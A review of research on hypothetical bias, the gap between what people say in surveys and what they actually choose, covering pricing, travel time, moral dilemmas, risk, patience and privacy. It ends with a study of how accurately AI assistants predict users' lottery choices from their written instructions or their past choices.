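Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by secret ballot whether to naturalise individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet with details about each applicant, such as country of origin and education. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto used these votes to test five survey designs, all of which asked Swiss respondents about imaginary applicants. Four designs described the applicants in a short text or a table of features, one at a time or in pairs. The fifth also used pairs, but respondents had to choose one applicant from each.

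The surveys reproduced the effects of the applicants' features well. The design that came closest showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each one. Its estimates of how much a feature changed support for an applicant were, on average, within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

This is good evidence that a survey can reveal what matters to a group of people, even on a subject where respondents might hide their views. It doesn't show that the survey could predict any one person's vote, because the ballots were secret. It also doesn't show whether people give a price its proper weight, because voters didn't have to pay for what they chose.

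### Travel time, where surveys give values that are too low

People often pay more to save time than their survey answers suggest. Brownstone and colleagues (2003) studied morning commuters on Interstate 15 in San Diego, where drivers could pay to avoid congestion. The commuters' actual choices implied a much higher value of time than surveys did. Because they were not taking part in an experiment, their choices are an unusually realistic benchmark. Brownstone and Small (2005) later found that the survey value was less than half the observed one.

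A real toll lane may differ from the imagined one in other ways, such as being more reliable. Krčál and colleagues (2019) ruled this out in the laboratory. They gave participants the same choices between waiting and money in two conditions, but participants actually had to wait and received the money in only one of them. The hypothetical value of time was 70% of the real one.

For an assistant that plans routes, the usual correction of lowering stated values would then be a mistake. Suppose a user's answers imply that they value an hour at $15, and a $6 toll would save 20 minutes. The saving appears to be worth only $5, so the assistant takes the slower road. But if the bias ratio is 0.7, the user's real value is about $21 an hour, the saving is worth $7.14, and they would rather pay the toll. A designer who knew only the studies of mugs and donations might divide the $15 by 1.35, making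 the assistant even less likely to choose the toll road.

The reversal does not hold for all travel. Li and colleagues (2018) found that Sydney commuters' survey answers gave about the right value of time for car trips but too high a value for public transport. In health, the surveys predicted too few chlamydia tests but too many pharmacy checks. The field alone is therefore a poor guide to whether survey estimates will be too high or too low.

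The type of good may be a better guide to whether people overstate or understate what they would pay. Kang and Camerer (2013) found that people paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when the threat was real than when it was hypothetical. People also pay to avoid sitting in traffic, so this result fits the traffic finding. But commuters on a slow bus also pay to avoid delay, and Li and colleagues found that they overstated what they would pay.

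### Do feature weights survive?

Haghani and colleagues observe that many studies find bias in total willingness to pay or in how often people buy, but not in the relative weights people give to features. In the standard example, from Lusk and Schroeder (2004), people choosing between beef steaks overstated how likely they were to buy one, but the extra amount they would pay for better quality was about the same with and without real money. Alfnes and colleagues (2006) found a similar result for salmon. In an experiment by Ready and colleagues (2010) on restoring land after wildfires, people chose to donate about three times as often when the money was imaginary.

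A constant error c would produce this pattern. If the pattern held generally, a designer could rely on a questionnaire to choose between products and ask the user only whether to buy.

However, there are many exceptions. Alemu and Olsen (2018), studying novel foods, and Liebe and colleagues (2019), studying ethically produced tea, both found that people put too high a price on individual features when the choices were hypothetical. The value of travel time, itself a ratio of the weights on time and money, was clearly wrong in San Diego and in the laboratory. In Sydney, more drivers were classed as biased by their value of a kilometre than by measures of their overall behaviour, which is the opposite of what the steak experiment would suggest.

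The moral appeal of a product may explain some of the exceptions. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012) found a significant bias in the value people placed on features when they chose contributions to a wildlife campaign, but not when they chose a restaurant voucher or similar neutral good. Taylor and colleagues (2010) found a much larger bias in feature values for planting trees in public places than for a private good. A profile is therefore more likely to overstate a person's preference for fair-trade coffee or low emissions than for a quiet dishwasher.

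Stated values can sometimes indicate who values a feature more, even when they are too high. Sanjuán-López and Resano-Ezcaray (2020) found that shoppers overstated what they would pay for features of saffron, but those who stated higher values also tended to have higher real ones.

In other cases, different features matter most in hypothetical and real choices. Aoki and colleagues (2010) gave people information about food additives and compared a survey with an experiment in which participants had to buy and eat the food. Choices depended more on health-risk information in the survey and more on flavour information in the experiment. A profile built from that survey would give health too much weight relative to taste, and scaling every value down by the same factor would not correct this.

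## Does the gap appear for moral, risk and privacy values too?

A profile for an assistant that writes, books and negotiates has to cover more than prices. It might record what the user would give up for someone else's sake, how much risk they accept, how long they would wait for a better deal, and what they want to keep private. Researchers who compared what people say with what they do found large gaps in some moral experiments, in gambles for large sums and in privacy, but little or no gap for patience. The moral gap depended heavily on how fully the researchers described the situation.

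### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each, which they could spend on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. Each participant met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and then decided 20 times, from another room, how much to pay. Paying £1 cancelled a shock, paying nothing left it at full strength, and amounts in between weakened it. Participants watched the stranger's hand on a video feed. At the end, a random draw multiplied whatever money they had left, to a maximum of £200.

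Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 of the £20 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. The first group therefore said they would give up £18.47 to prevent pain, and the second gave up £7.48, a bias ratio of about 2.5. FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 people to predict how the two versions would differ, and 74% expected participants to inflict less harm when the shocks and money were real.

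However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. The short description asked readers whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The reported average and standard deviation would result if 24 of the 26 readers gave up all the money and two kept it all. The people in the laboratory had 20 chances to compromise, and all of them kept some of the money. Part of the gap may therefore come from the all-or-nothing question.

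FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real experiment:

| Version | People | What participants did | Money kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scenario | 26 | Read a brief description | £1.53 |
| Longer scenario | 63 | Read a fuller description | More than with the short scenario |
| Trial by trial | 18 | Made all 20 decisions on a computer, imagining the money and the shocks | More again |
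| Near-real | 15 | Also met the stranger and felt the sample shock | About the same as in the real version |
| Real | 20 | Also received £20 and watched the shocks | £12.52 |

The amount kept rose significantly at each step between the hypothetical versions. People in the near-real version had no money to lose and knew that nobody would be hurt, yet on average they chose much as the real group did. This suggests that most of the original gap came from the sparse description and the form of the question, and little from the absence of real stakes.

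The groups were small, however, so if the amounts varied as much in the near-real group as in the real one, the experiment could have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction. The shocks were also staged, with a stranger who worked for the researchers and a video of shocks recorded earlier. Anyone who suspected this had less reason to pay. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 who were most convinced still kept £11.75 on average.

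As in most of the pricing experiments, different people took part in each version, so the results can't show whether someone who sounds generous in a scenario is more generous than others when the money is real.

### More detail, more realism?

Presentation can change moral answers a great deal even when nothing is at stake. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave this dilemma to 40 people, half in writing and half in virtual reality. Of those who read it, 10% said they would push the man, while 70% of those in virtual reality pushed him. A voice in the virtual scene told participants that they could save the five by pushing him, which may have encouraged some of them.

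A more believable scenario isn't always a better guide to real decisions. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked people whether a character should divert harm from five people to one. In the trolley story, more people said yes if the character was a passenger than if he was a bystander. In a story about a game show, where the harm was losing prize money, more said yes if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant. Participants found the game show more believable, but when the researchers staged it with real decisions, people's views on what the person should do followed the pattern of the trolley story.

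### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a real trolley problem with animals. Students at Ghent University saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told them that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

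Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 others who read a description of the same situation, 66% said they would press it. The students gained no money from either choice, so personal profit cannot explain this gap, though it might explain part of the gap in Cambridge.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether each student's ratings of the actions in ten written dilemmas predicted that student's decision about the mice. Students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button for the imagined mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link. For the real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive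 value for actual behavior".

Critics thought this was too strong. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, pointed out that finding a significant link in one group but not in the other does not show that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 around the 1.35, so the data are consistent both with no link and with a link as strong as the one for imagined mice.

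Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the difference between each student's approval of acting and of not acting, and found an odds ratio of 1.56, just short of significance. They also argued that trolley problems are best for studying how people's minds work in general and that researchers should not treat them as tests of moral personality. A profile would use them much like such tests.

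In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study had too few participants to compare the two links. They rejected the reanalysis, partly because subtracting the ratings discards information, and maintained that the dilemmas predicted little.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The students who faced the cages had rated the dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, so they had more time to change their minds than the others, who went on to the imagined mice after finishing their ratings. Many students also suspected that no shock would come. On average they were 55% sure of this, although Bostyn and colleagues found that allowing for it did not change the results.

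Later experiments found more of a link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a follow-up by Bostyn and colleagues, 794 people decided whether to let two people receive painful shocks or to shock a third person instead, and this time the shocks were real. According to the summary, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" people's real choices. When participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mainly to share the pain more evenly. A profile that recorded only "harm as few people as possible" would leave out this concern for fairness.

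Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that hypothetical answers can predict real choices years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered six ordinary trolley problems four to five years before. In the new study, they decided which of several other participants would lose a $1 bonus, while their own bonus was safe. Their old answers predicted these choices to a statistically significant degree. But Dickinson chose a sample large enough to detect a link that explained only about 2% of the variation, so a significant result does not mean that the old answers predict any one person's choices well.

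### Risk: the gap grows with the stakes

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury measured how cautious people are by offering them ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both gambles and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the safer gamble the first four times and then switch to the riskier one, while more cautious people would switch later.

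Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, first hypothetically and then with real money. The table shows the average number of safe choices. People made a little over five safe choices on average with the original small prizes, which were real.

| Prizes multiplied by | Top prize | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $77.00 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | $192.50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
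| 90 | $346.50 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but hardly changed when the larger prizes were imaginary. At the highest prize level, a person who makes seven safe choices turns down a gamble with a 70% chance of $346.50 and a 30% chance of $9. The safer gamble they choose instead pays $76 less on average. Many of the same people would have taken the riskier gamble in a questionnaire.

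Harrison and colleagues (2005) objected that participants always faced the choices in the same order, so earlier rounds might have affected later ones. Holt and Laury ran a new experiment that removed the order effect, and again found that larger prizes made people more cautious only when the money was real. The original study also had fewer than 20 people in each of the groups for the two highest prize levels.

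Other comparisons found no gap. In *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* (2023), Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and payment made no significant difference to their choices. Unpaid questions may therefore measure people's general attitude to risk fairly well but miss how much more careful they become when they could lose a large sum. An assistant relying on such answers might sensibly skip the insurance on a $15 concert ticket, but then book a non-refundable $3,000 holiday that its user would have considered too risky.

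### Patience: paid and unpaid answers are often alike

Researchers measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Johnson and Bickel (2002), in *Within-Subject Comparison of Real and Hypothetical Money Rewards in Delay Discounting*, asked six people to make such choices with both real and imaginary rewards of $10 to $250. Five of the six showed no systematic difference between the real and imaginary choices.

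Six people are too few to establish a rule, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2023) divided about 2,000 participants in Spain, Nigeria and the United Kingdom into three groups. Some received what they chose, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and some received nothing for their choices. The groups were about equally patient.

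This is encouraging for a designer who wants to ask whether a user would wait three weeks to save $40. However, even the paid participants made only one choice, between sums of money. A user who waits with a broken dishwasher has to put up with the delay every day, and can change their mind at any point.

### Privacy: concern and disclosure

In *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012) let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops. The shops were almost identical, but one asked for the buyer's income and full date of birth, and the other asked for their favourite colour and year of birth. When the more intrusive shop was €1 cheaper, almost everyone bought there. When the prices were the same, buyers split about evenly between the two shops. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information,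 and 75% said their interest was very strong.

This does not strictly measure hypothetical bias, because the survey question and the purchase differed in more than their stakes. A person can care strongly about privacy in general and still think a date of birth is worth less than €1. A proper test would ask people to imagine the same two shops at the same prices. Norberg, Horne and Horne came closer in *The Privacy Paradox* (2007). They asked students which personal information they would disclose, and some weeks later had a market researcher request the same information. The students gave away significantly more than they had said they would.

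People may also overlook privacy when they shop. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, displayed privacy ratings next to search results. Participants paid about 60 cents more, on goods costing around $15, to buy from shops with better ratings. So the gap between concern and disclosure depends partly on how visible privacy is when people choose, which matters for any assistant that grants permissions for its user.

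### Some people would contradict themselves anyway

People can give different answers to the same hypothetical question on different days, so a mismatch between a questionnaire and a later choice does not prove that the questionnaire was biased.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people repeatedly which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order, and only five people were perfectly consistent. People departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion.

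In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. They recruited 1,410 and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as life expectancy after the transplant, years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, 6 to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual answer, and the rate was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. The people who dropped out or failed attention checks might have been even less consistent.

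Every question was hypothetical, so these changes were not hypothetical bias, and some of them may not have been mistakes. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, which could reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what mattered to them. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to different features.

Even these modest rates produce many contradictions. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability d each time, independently, the chance that any two of their answers disagree is:

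P(disagree) = 2·d·(1 − d)

For d = 6% this is 11%, and for d = 20% it is 32%. So if real choices varied as much as survey answers, comparing one answer with one real choice would make between about one in ten and one in three people appear to have misdescribed themselves, even with no hypothetical bias.

A researcher can separate the two errors by asking the hypothetical question twice and then observing the real choice after a similar interval. If 18 of 100 users change their answer between the two surveys, and 30 make a real choice that differs from their second answer, only the extra 12 need an explanation beyond ordinary instability. The direction of the changes shows whether the survey was biased. If 27 of the 30 disclosed information they had said they would withhold, and three did the reverse, the survey was biased towards privacy. An even split of 15 and 15 would mean only that the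 real choice was harder to predict.

Instability can also distort group averages, because random changes pull a lopsided result towards an even split. In the mouse experiment, 16% of students left the button alone in reality and 34% said they would. If the true figure was 16% and a random 20% of the survey answers were the opposite of what the student would do, about 30% would have said they would leave it alone. Noise could therefore explain much of the gap if it affected only the survey, but none of it if people were equally changeable in front of the real cages. Bostyn and colleagues did not ask the same question twice, so we can't tell from their data which is closer to the truth.

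The same problem limits an assistant's match rate, the share of a person's own choices that it predicts correctly. An assistant that knew everyone's usual answer to the repeated kidney questions would still be wrong 6 to 20% of the time. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. An 80% match rate could therefore be close to the best possible on a question people find hard, but poor on one they always answer the same way.

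## Why do people answer hypothetical questions differently?

People overstate what they would pay much more often than they understate it, so random changes of mind can't be the only reason their answers and choices disagree. Economists and psychologists have proposed six main causes of this bias. Lee and Hwang (2016), quoted by Haghani and colleagues, wrote that researchers had not yet agreed on what drives it. Several causes may affect the same survey, but each should produce a different pattern in the data.

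| Cause | What would happen | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | With nothing at stake, people answer carelessly or say whatever comes easily | Noisier answers, which improve once they can matter |
| Strategy | People answer so as to influence what a firm or government offers | Overstatement or understatement, depending on what people think the survey is for |
| Self-image | People pick the option that makes them look good to the researcher or to themselves | A larger gap for ethical features |
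| Uncertainty | People don't know what the good is worth to them and give it the benefit of the doubt | A larger gap for unfamiliar goods and unsure answers |
| Budget neglect | People forget what else they need the money for | Income affects hypothetical answers less than real payments |
| Failure of imagination | People can't summon up the boredom, hunger or fear of the real situation | A gap that shrinks with vivid detail, even without stakes |

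### When the truth is the best answer

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, treat answering a survey as a choice like any other, in which people give the answer they think will get them what they want. A question is incentive compatible if that answer is the truthful one. They made this argument earlier, with Mark Machina, in a draft included in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*, the proceedings of an October 2000 workshop.

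Suppose a town is deciding whether to clean up a river, and everyone will pay an $80 tax if the project goes ahead.

1. In a binding referendum, a resident who values the cleaner river at $100 gains $20 if the project passes, and one who values it at $60 loses $20. Neither can do better than to vote for the outcome they prefer, whatever other people do.
2. If the referendum is only advisory, the best vote stays the same as long as more yes votes make the government more likely to act.
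3. If the government surveys a random sample of residents instead, each respondent still has some influence, and will still pay the tax if the project goes ahead.
4. If the government may ignore the survey, each answer matters less, but the better answer doesn't change. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, state this as a formal proposition.

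One formula covers all four cases:

Average gain from saying yes = Δ · (v − c)

Here Δ is the amount by which one more yes raises the chance that the project goes ahead, v is what the project is worth to the respondent, and c is the tax. If Δ is one in 10,000, the resident who values the river at $60 loses a fifth of a cent on average by saying yes. That loss is a weak reason to think hard, but it is still a reason to answer truthfully. If Δ is zero, the answer doesn't affect the outcome, so the theory makes no prediction.

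Consequentiality, the respondent's belief that the answer may affect what happens and what they pay, therefore matters a great deal in this theory. But truthful answers are guaranteed only if the payment is also compulsory, there are just two options, and the answer doesn't influence any other decision the respondent cares about. With three options, people may do better by backing their second choice if it is more likely to win, as voters sometimes do in elections. Most discrete choice experiments therefore can't guarantee truthful answers, even if respondents believe that the survey matters.

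When payment is voluntary, people have a reason to say they would pay even if they wouldn't. If a charity asks people whether they would give $20 to a fund for a forest, saying yes encourages the charity to start collecting. Once it does, they can still benefit from the forest without giving. The survey should therefore overstate what the forest is worth to people, and the donations should understate it.

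New products create a similar incentive. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they would want a new $690 dishwasher has reason to tell the manufacturer that they would buy it. Saying yes makes the dishwasher more likely to go on sale, and they can decide later whether to pay for it. When a product is already on sale, people have an incentive to seem more price-sensitive than they are, in the hope of keeping the price down. Carson and Groves say these incentives explain a long-standing puzzle in market research, where surveys overpredict sales of new products but make buyers of existing ones look more price-sensitive than they are in shops.

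### A vote on baseball tickets

Carson and colleagues tested the theory in 2001 at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a souvenir ticket stub from the 1996 game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. set a new world record for consecutive games played. If more than half voted yes, everyone had to pay, including those who had voted no.

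In some groups, a die roll decided whether a successful vote would count. In two other groups, people who didn't have to pay because of the die roll still got the stub. With a 20% chance of paying $10, a stub then cost $2 on average, so someone who valued it at $5 had good reason to vote yes.

| Chance of paying if the vote passed | If the die cancelled payment | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
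| 100% | Not applicable | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | No stub | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | No stub | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | No stub | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% (hypothetical) | Not applicable | 58 | 60.3% |
| 80% | Free stub | 55 | 58.2% |
| 20% | Free stub | 49 | 71.4% |

When people could get a stub only by paying, about 45% voted yes, whether the vote was certain to count or had only a 20% chance of counting. More people voted yes when the vote could not count, and even more did when a yes vote was likely to bring a free stub. This last result is good evidence that people answer strategically when they have a clear reason to.

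The hypothetical votes were also noisier, as one would expect if people put in less effort. But low effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random answers would pull a 45% yes vote towards 50%, not past it to 60%. With only 58 voters, though, a true figure of 50% is still possible. Luchini and Watson's choice experiment is also evidence against low effort as the main cause, because real money did little to improve people's choices.

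The groups were too small to show that the chance of paying makes no difference. The published estimates are compatible with a difference of about 16 percentage points, in either direction, between a 20% chance of paying and certainty. That is about as large as the gap between the hypothetical votes and the other votes.

### Is "hypothetical bias" one thing?

Carson and Groves think the term "hypothetical bias" lumps together three comparisons. In many laboratory tests, researchers tell one group that its answers will have no effect, then compare those answers with real payments. Carson and Groves call such tests "completely useless" for judging surveys that respondents believe may influence a decision. In studies of donations, both the survey and the payments are poor measures of value, so the difference between them doesn't measure the survey's error. In studies of new private goods, the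 incentives should lead respondents to overstate their interest in buying.

Surveys do not always overstate how much people value goods. *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation* (Zawojska and Czajkowski, 2015) describes a 1996 meta-analysis of 616 comparisons for goods such as recreation sites. Survey values were on average 0.89 times the values researchers inferred from behaviour, such as spending on travel. Zawojska and Czajkowski conclude that surveys give valid results whenever they meet the conditions for incentive compatibility.

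Critics raised their main objection before this theory existed. Cummings and Harrison (1994), quoted by Carson and Groves, argued that economic theory does not cover choices in which both the good and the payment are imaginary. Only evidence could then show whether those choices match real ones, and they saw no compelling evidence that they do. Carson and Groves agree that a theory was missing and offer one, but it covers only questions that respondents think may matter. Harrison (2024) still holds, in *Real choices and hypothetical choices*, that behaviour changes when the stakes are hypothetical.

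Some experiments also cast doubt on the claim that any chance of consequences is enough. Cummings and Taylor (1998) varied the chance that a vote would be binding, and votes matched those in a real referendum only when that chance was above 50%. Carson and colleagues reply that the vote was not a true take-it-or-leave-it offer. People in Atlanta were voting on whether to pay for information booklets for poor people in New Mexico, and they may have thought someone else would pay if they didn't.

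That reply is harder to apply to Mitani and Flores (2012), who assigned each participant a cash value for the good. Zawojska and Czajkowski report that participants mostly voted in line with these values, but did so less often as the chance that the result would be binding fell from 25% to 1%. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, likewise concluded that truthful answers are possible if people see "more than a weak chance" of influencing policy.

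The theory can also be hard to refute. Zawojska and Czajkowski suggest that respondents wanted to keep the price down when survey values for an existing private good are below market values, and wanted the good to be available when survey values are above them. When the two match, the motives may have cancelled out. A fair test has to control what people believe will result from their answers, as the ticket vote did.

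In *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, Little, Broadbent and Berrens looked for the predicted pattern across 96 studies. Researchers reported a significant gap in 42% of comparisons that used referendums on public goods (13 of 31) and 64% of those that used yes-or-no questions about private goods (29 of 45). This difference is in the direction Carson and Groves predict. However, the gap was also less common when researchers asked open questions about public goods, even though the theory does not count such questions as incentive compatible.

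People also make mistakes, which Carson and Groves concede their original theory ignored. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) combined four studies in which participants knew exactly how much money a binding vote could bring them. Of 603 votes, 92.2% were in the voter's financial interest. The rest were errors made despite real money and a simple question, though most occurred when little money was at stake.

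### Causes other than incentives

People may want to look good even when they have nothing to gain from the survey's result. Menapace and Raffaelli (2020), in *Unraveling hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments*, compared grocery shoppers' survey answers with data on their real preferences. They found evidence that people used direct answers to signal something about themselves, and that this affected their answers about public features of products, which are features that also matter to other people. This fits the earlier finding of a bias for a wildlife campaign but not for a restaurant voucher.

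Besides signalling, shoppers' mistaken beliefs about their own or other people's values affected their answers, including those about private features. Asking indirectly, which gives people less reason to signal, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. In a study by Champ and colleagues (1997), which Haghani and colleagues describe, hypothetical donations were much higher than real ones. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only the hypothetical donors who were very certain. But leaving out the doubtful donors would reduce the overstatement even if something other than uncertainty had caused it.

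To create uncertainty, Vossler and McKee (2006) told participants only a $2 range for what a good would be worth to them, then rolled a die after the vote to set the exact amount. Poe and Vossler found no overall bias in the willingness to pay that these votes implied. Uncertainty about a good's value therefore seems to make answers more variable without raising them on average. It would inflate a profile only if people also tended to say yes when in doubt.

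Direct tests of budget neglect are harder to find, but the ticket vote offers a hint. Across the whole experiment, people with higher incomes were more likely to vote yes, but in the hypothetical vote they were somewhat less likely to. This is consistent with people who had to watch their spending no longer doing so when the $10 was imaginary. However, the effect was small, and only 58 people took part in the hypothetical vote.

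Calm people fail to imagine strong feelings, so they are bad at predicting what they will do when they are hungry, bored or afraid. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. The shock experiment supports this explanation. Making the scenario more vivid closed most of the difference between hypothetical and real choices without real money, which a lack of incentives can't explain.

This cause can also explain understatement, such as the low value laboratory participants put on their time when they only imagined waiting. But it can't explain every gap, since a $10 ticket stub arouses little emotion.

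### Which entries in a profile would be wrong?

Unlike someone answering a survey, a user who answers questions for their own assistant will pay for what it buys based on those answers, so by Carson and Groves's reasoning the user should tell the truth. That incentive is weaker if the assistant must ask before it buys. Saying yes to a quiet dishwasher then only adds an offer that the user can turn down later, much like saying yes to a new product in a survey. Both points are inferences from the theory, not results from tests of assistants.

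The table matches each cause with the entries it seems most likely to distort. "Observed" means researchers found the effect in a survey or experiment, but applying it to a profile is always an inference.

| Cause | Entries at risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | Choices that seem remote, such as what to do if an airline cancels a flight; errors could go either way | Inference |
| Strategy | Interest in new products; price limits could be too low if the user thinks shops can see them | Observed for new and existing products; the point about shops seeing the profile is inference |
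| Self-image | Ethical features, such as fair-trade coffee; generosity to other people | Observed for public features of groceries; inference for generosity |
| Uncertainty | Features of goods the user has never owned | Inference |
| Budget neglect | Expensive extras that the user considers one at a time | Inference, with slight support from the ticket vote |
| Failure of imagination | Willingness to put up with delay or discomfort, such as a long layover | Observed for waiting in a laboratory; inference for travel |

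## How well do AI assistants act on what people tell them?

A profile may already contain errors, and an assistant can add more when it turns the profile into choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that an assistant with its user's written instructions predicted 71% of the user's choices, compared with 65% for an assistant with no information about the user.

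Researchers have also tested AI models on survey answers and on scenarios about sharing data. None of the studies described below reports giving an assistant a person's unpaid scenario answers and scoring it on that person's paid choices. The studies therefore show how well AI models use what people tell them, but not how much hypothetical bias adds to the models' errors.

### Telling an assistant or showing it

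Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267 of them. Each person went through four steps:

1. They chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose lotteries for them. They could look at their 13 choices while writing.
3. They decided whether an assistant acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions.
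4. They made 13 new choices between lotteries similar to the earlier ones.

Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, predict the 13 new choices from different kinds of information.

| What the assistant received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Two harder choices | About 71% |
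| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Random guessing would match 50%. The difference between instructions and past choices is statistically significant but small, at less than half a choice out of 13. The instructions added less than one correct prediction out of 13 to what the model got right with no information.

The assistant's match rate also varied by question, which the averages don't show. When one lottery was clearly better, the assistant matched 99% of people's choices using their past choices and 95% using their instructions. On the other questions, it matched about 70% and 66%.

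A more capable AI model might not do much better. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk attitudes to each person's first 13 choices, and its predictions matched 75% of the new ones. Part of the remaining error may come from people who would choose differently if asked the same question again. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because the new lotteries differed from the old ones.

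### Why the gap is not hypothetical bias

Every step could affect how much a participant earned. At the end, a random draw selected one of four sets of choices: the participant's own new choices, those of the assistant given their past choices, those of the assistant given their instructions, or those of the assistant they had picked. The researchers then played one lottery from that set for real money. Vague instructions could therefore cost a participant money, and so could careless answers in the first round, although the researchers never played the lotteries from that round.

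Both the choices and the instructions had real consequences, so the three-point gap measures how hard people find it to put their preferences into words. It would exist even without hypothetical bias.

The first round is a good model of a questionnaire that someone fills in for their own assistant, because the answers matter only through what the assistant does later. The 74% match rate is a rough guide to how well an assistant can act on such answers when people know that money depends on them. It may not apply to answers about large sums that people only imagine, because participants earned about $7 on average beyond their fixed fee, and in Holt and Laury's experiments real and hypothetical choices differed most when the prizes were much larger.

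### What people leave out of their instructions

Claude's instructions did almost as well as the choices they were based on, so text can carry most of the information in those choices. People's own instructions were much shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People more often mentioned the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it, while Claude more often used the words "expected" and "value".

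However, having an AI model write the instructions does not reliably fix the problem. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the model's match rate was only 71% when it worked from its own descriptions of people's choices, compared with 74% when it worked from Claude's.

Some preferences are also hard to describe. Suppose a person can have a small prize for certain or an 80% chance of a larger one. They then face another choice, between a 25% chance of the small prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a lottery is worth the utility u of its prize multiplied by the chance of winning. The person should take the small prize in the first case if

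u(small) > 0.8 · u(large)

and in the second if

0.25 · u(small) > 0.2 · u(large)

These are the same condition, because the second pair of lotteries is the first with both chances divided by four. Yet many people take the certain prize in the first pair and the riskier lottery in the second. To describe this preference, they would need to write something like "avoid risk if I can be certain of winning, but go for the bigger prize if both prizes are unlikely".

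Three quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal of this kind or a related one. Participants with more reversals had lower match rates, by 4.1 percentage points per reversal for instructions and 2.6 for past choices. Among participants with no reversals, the match rates for instructions and past choices did not differ significantly.

### Can users tell which method suits them?

Past choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Letting users decide which one the assistant should use may not help much. Among people for whom one assistant was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the assistant they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

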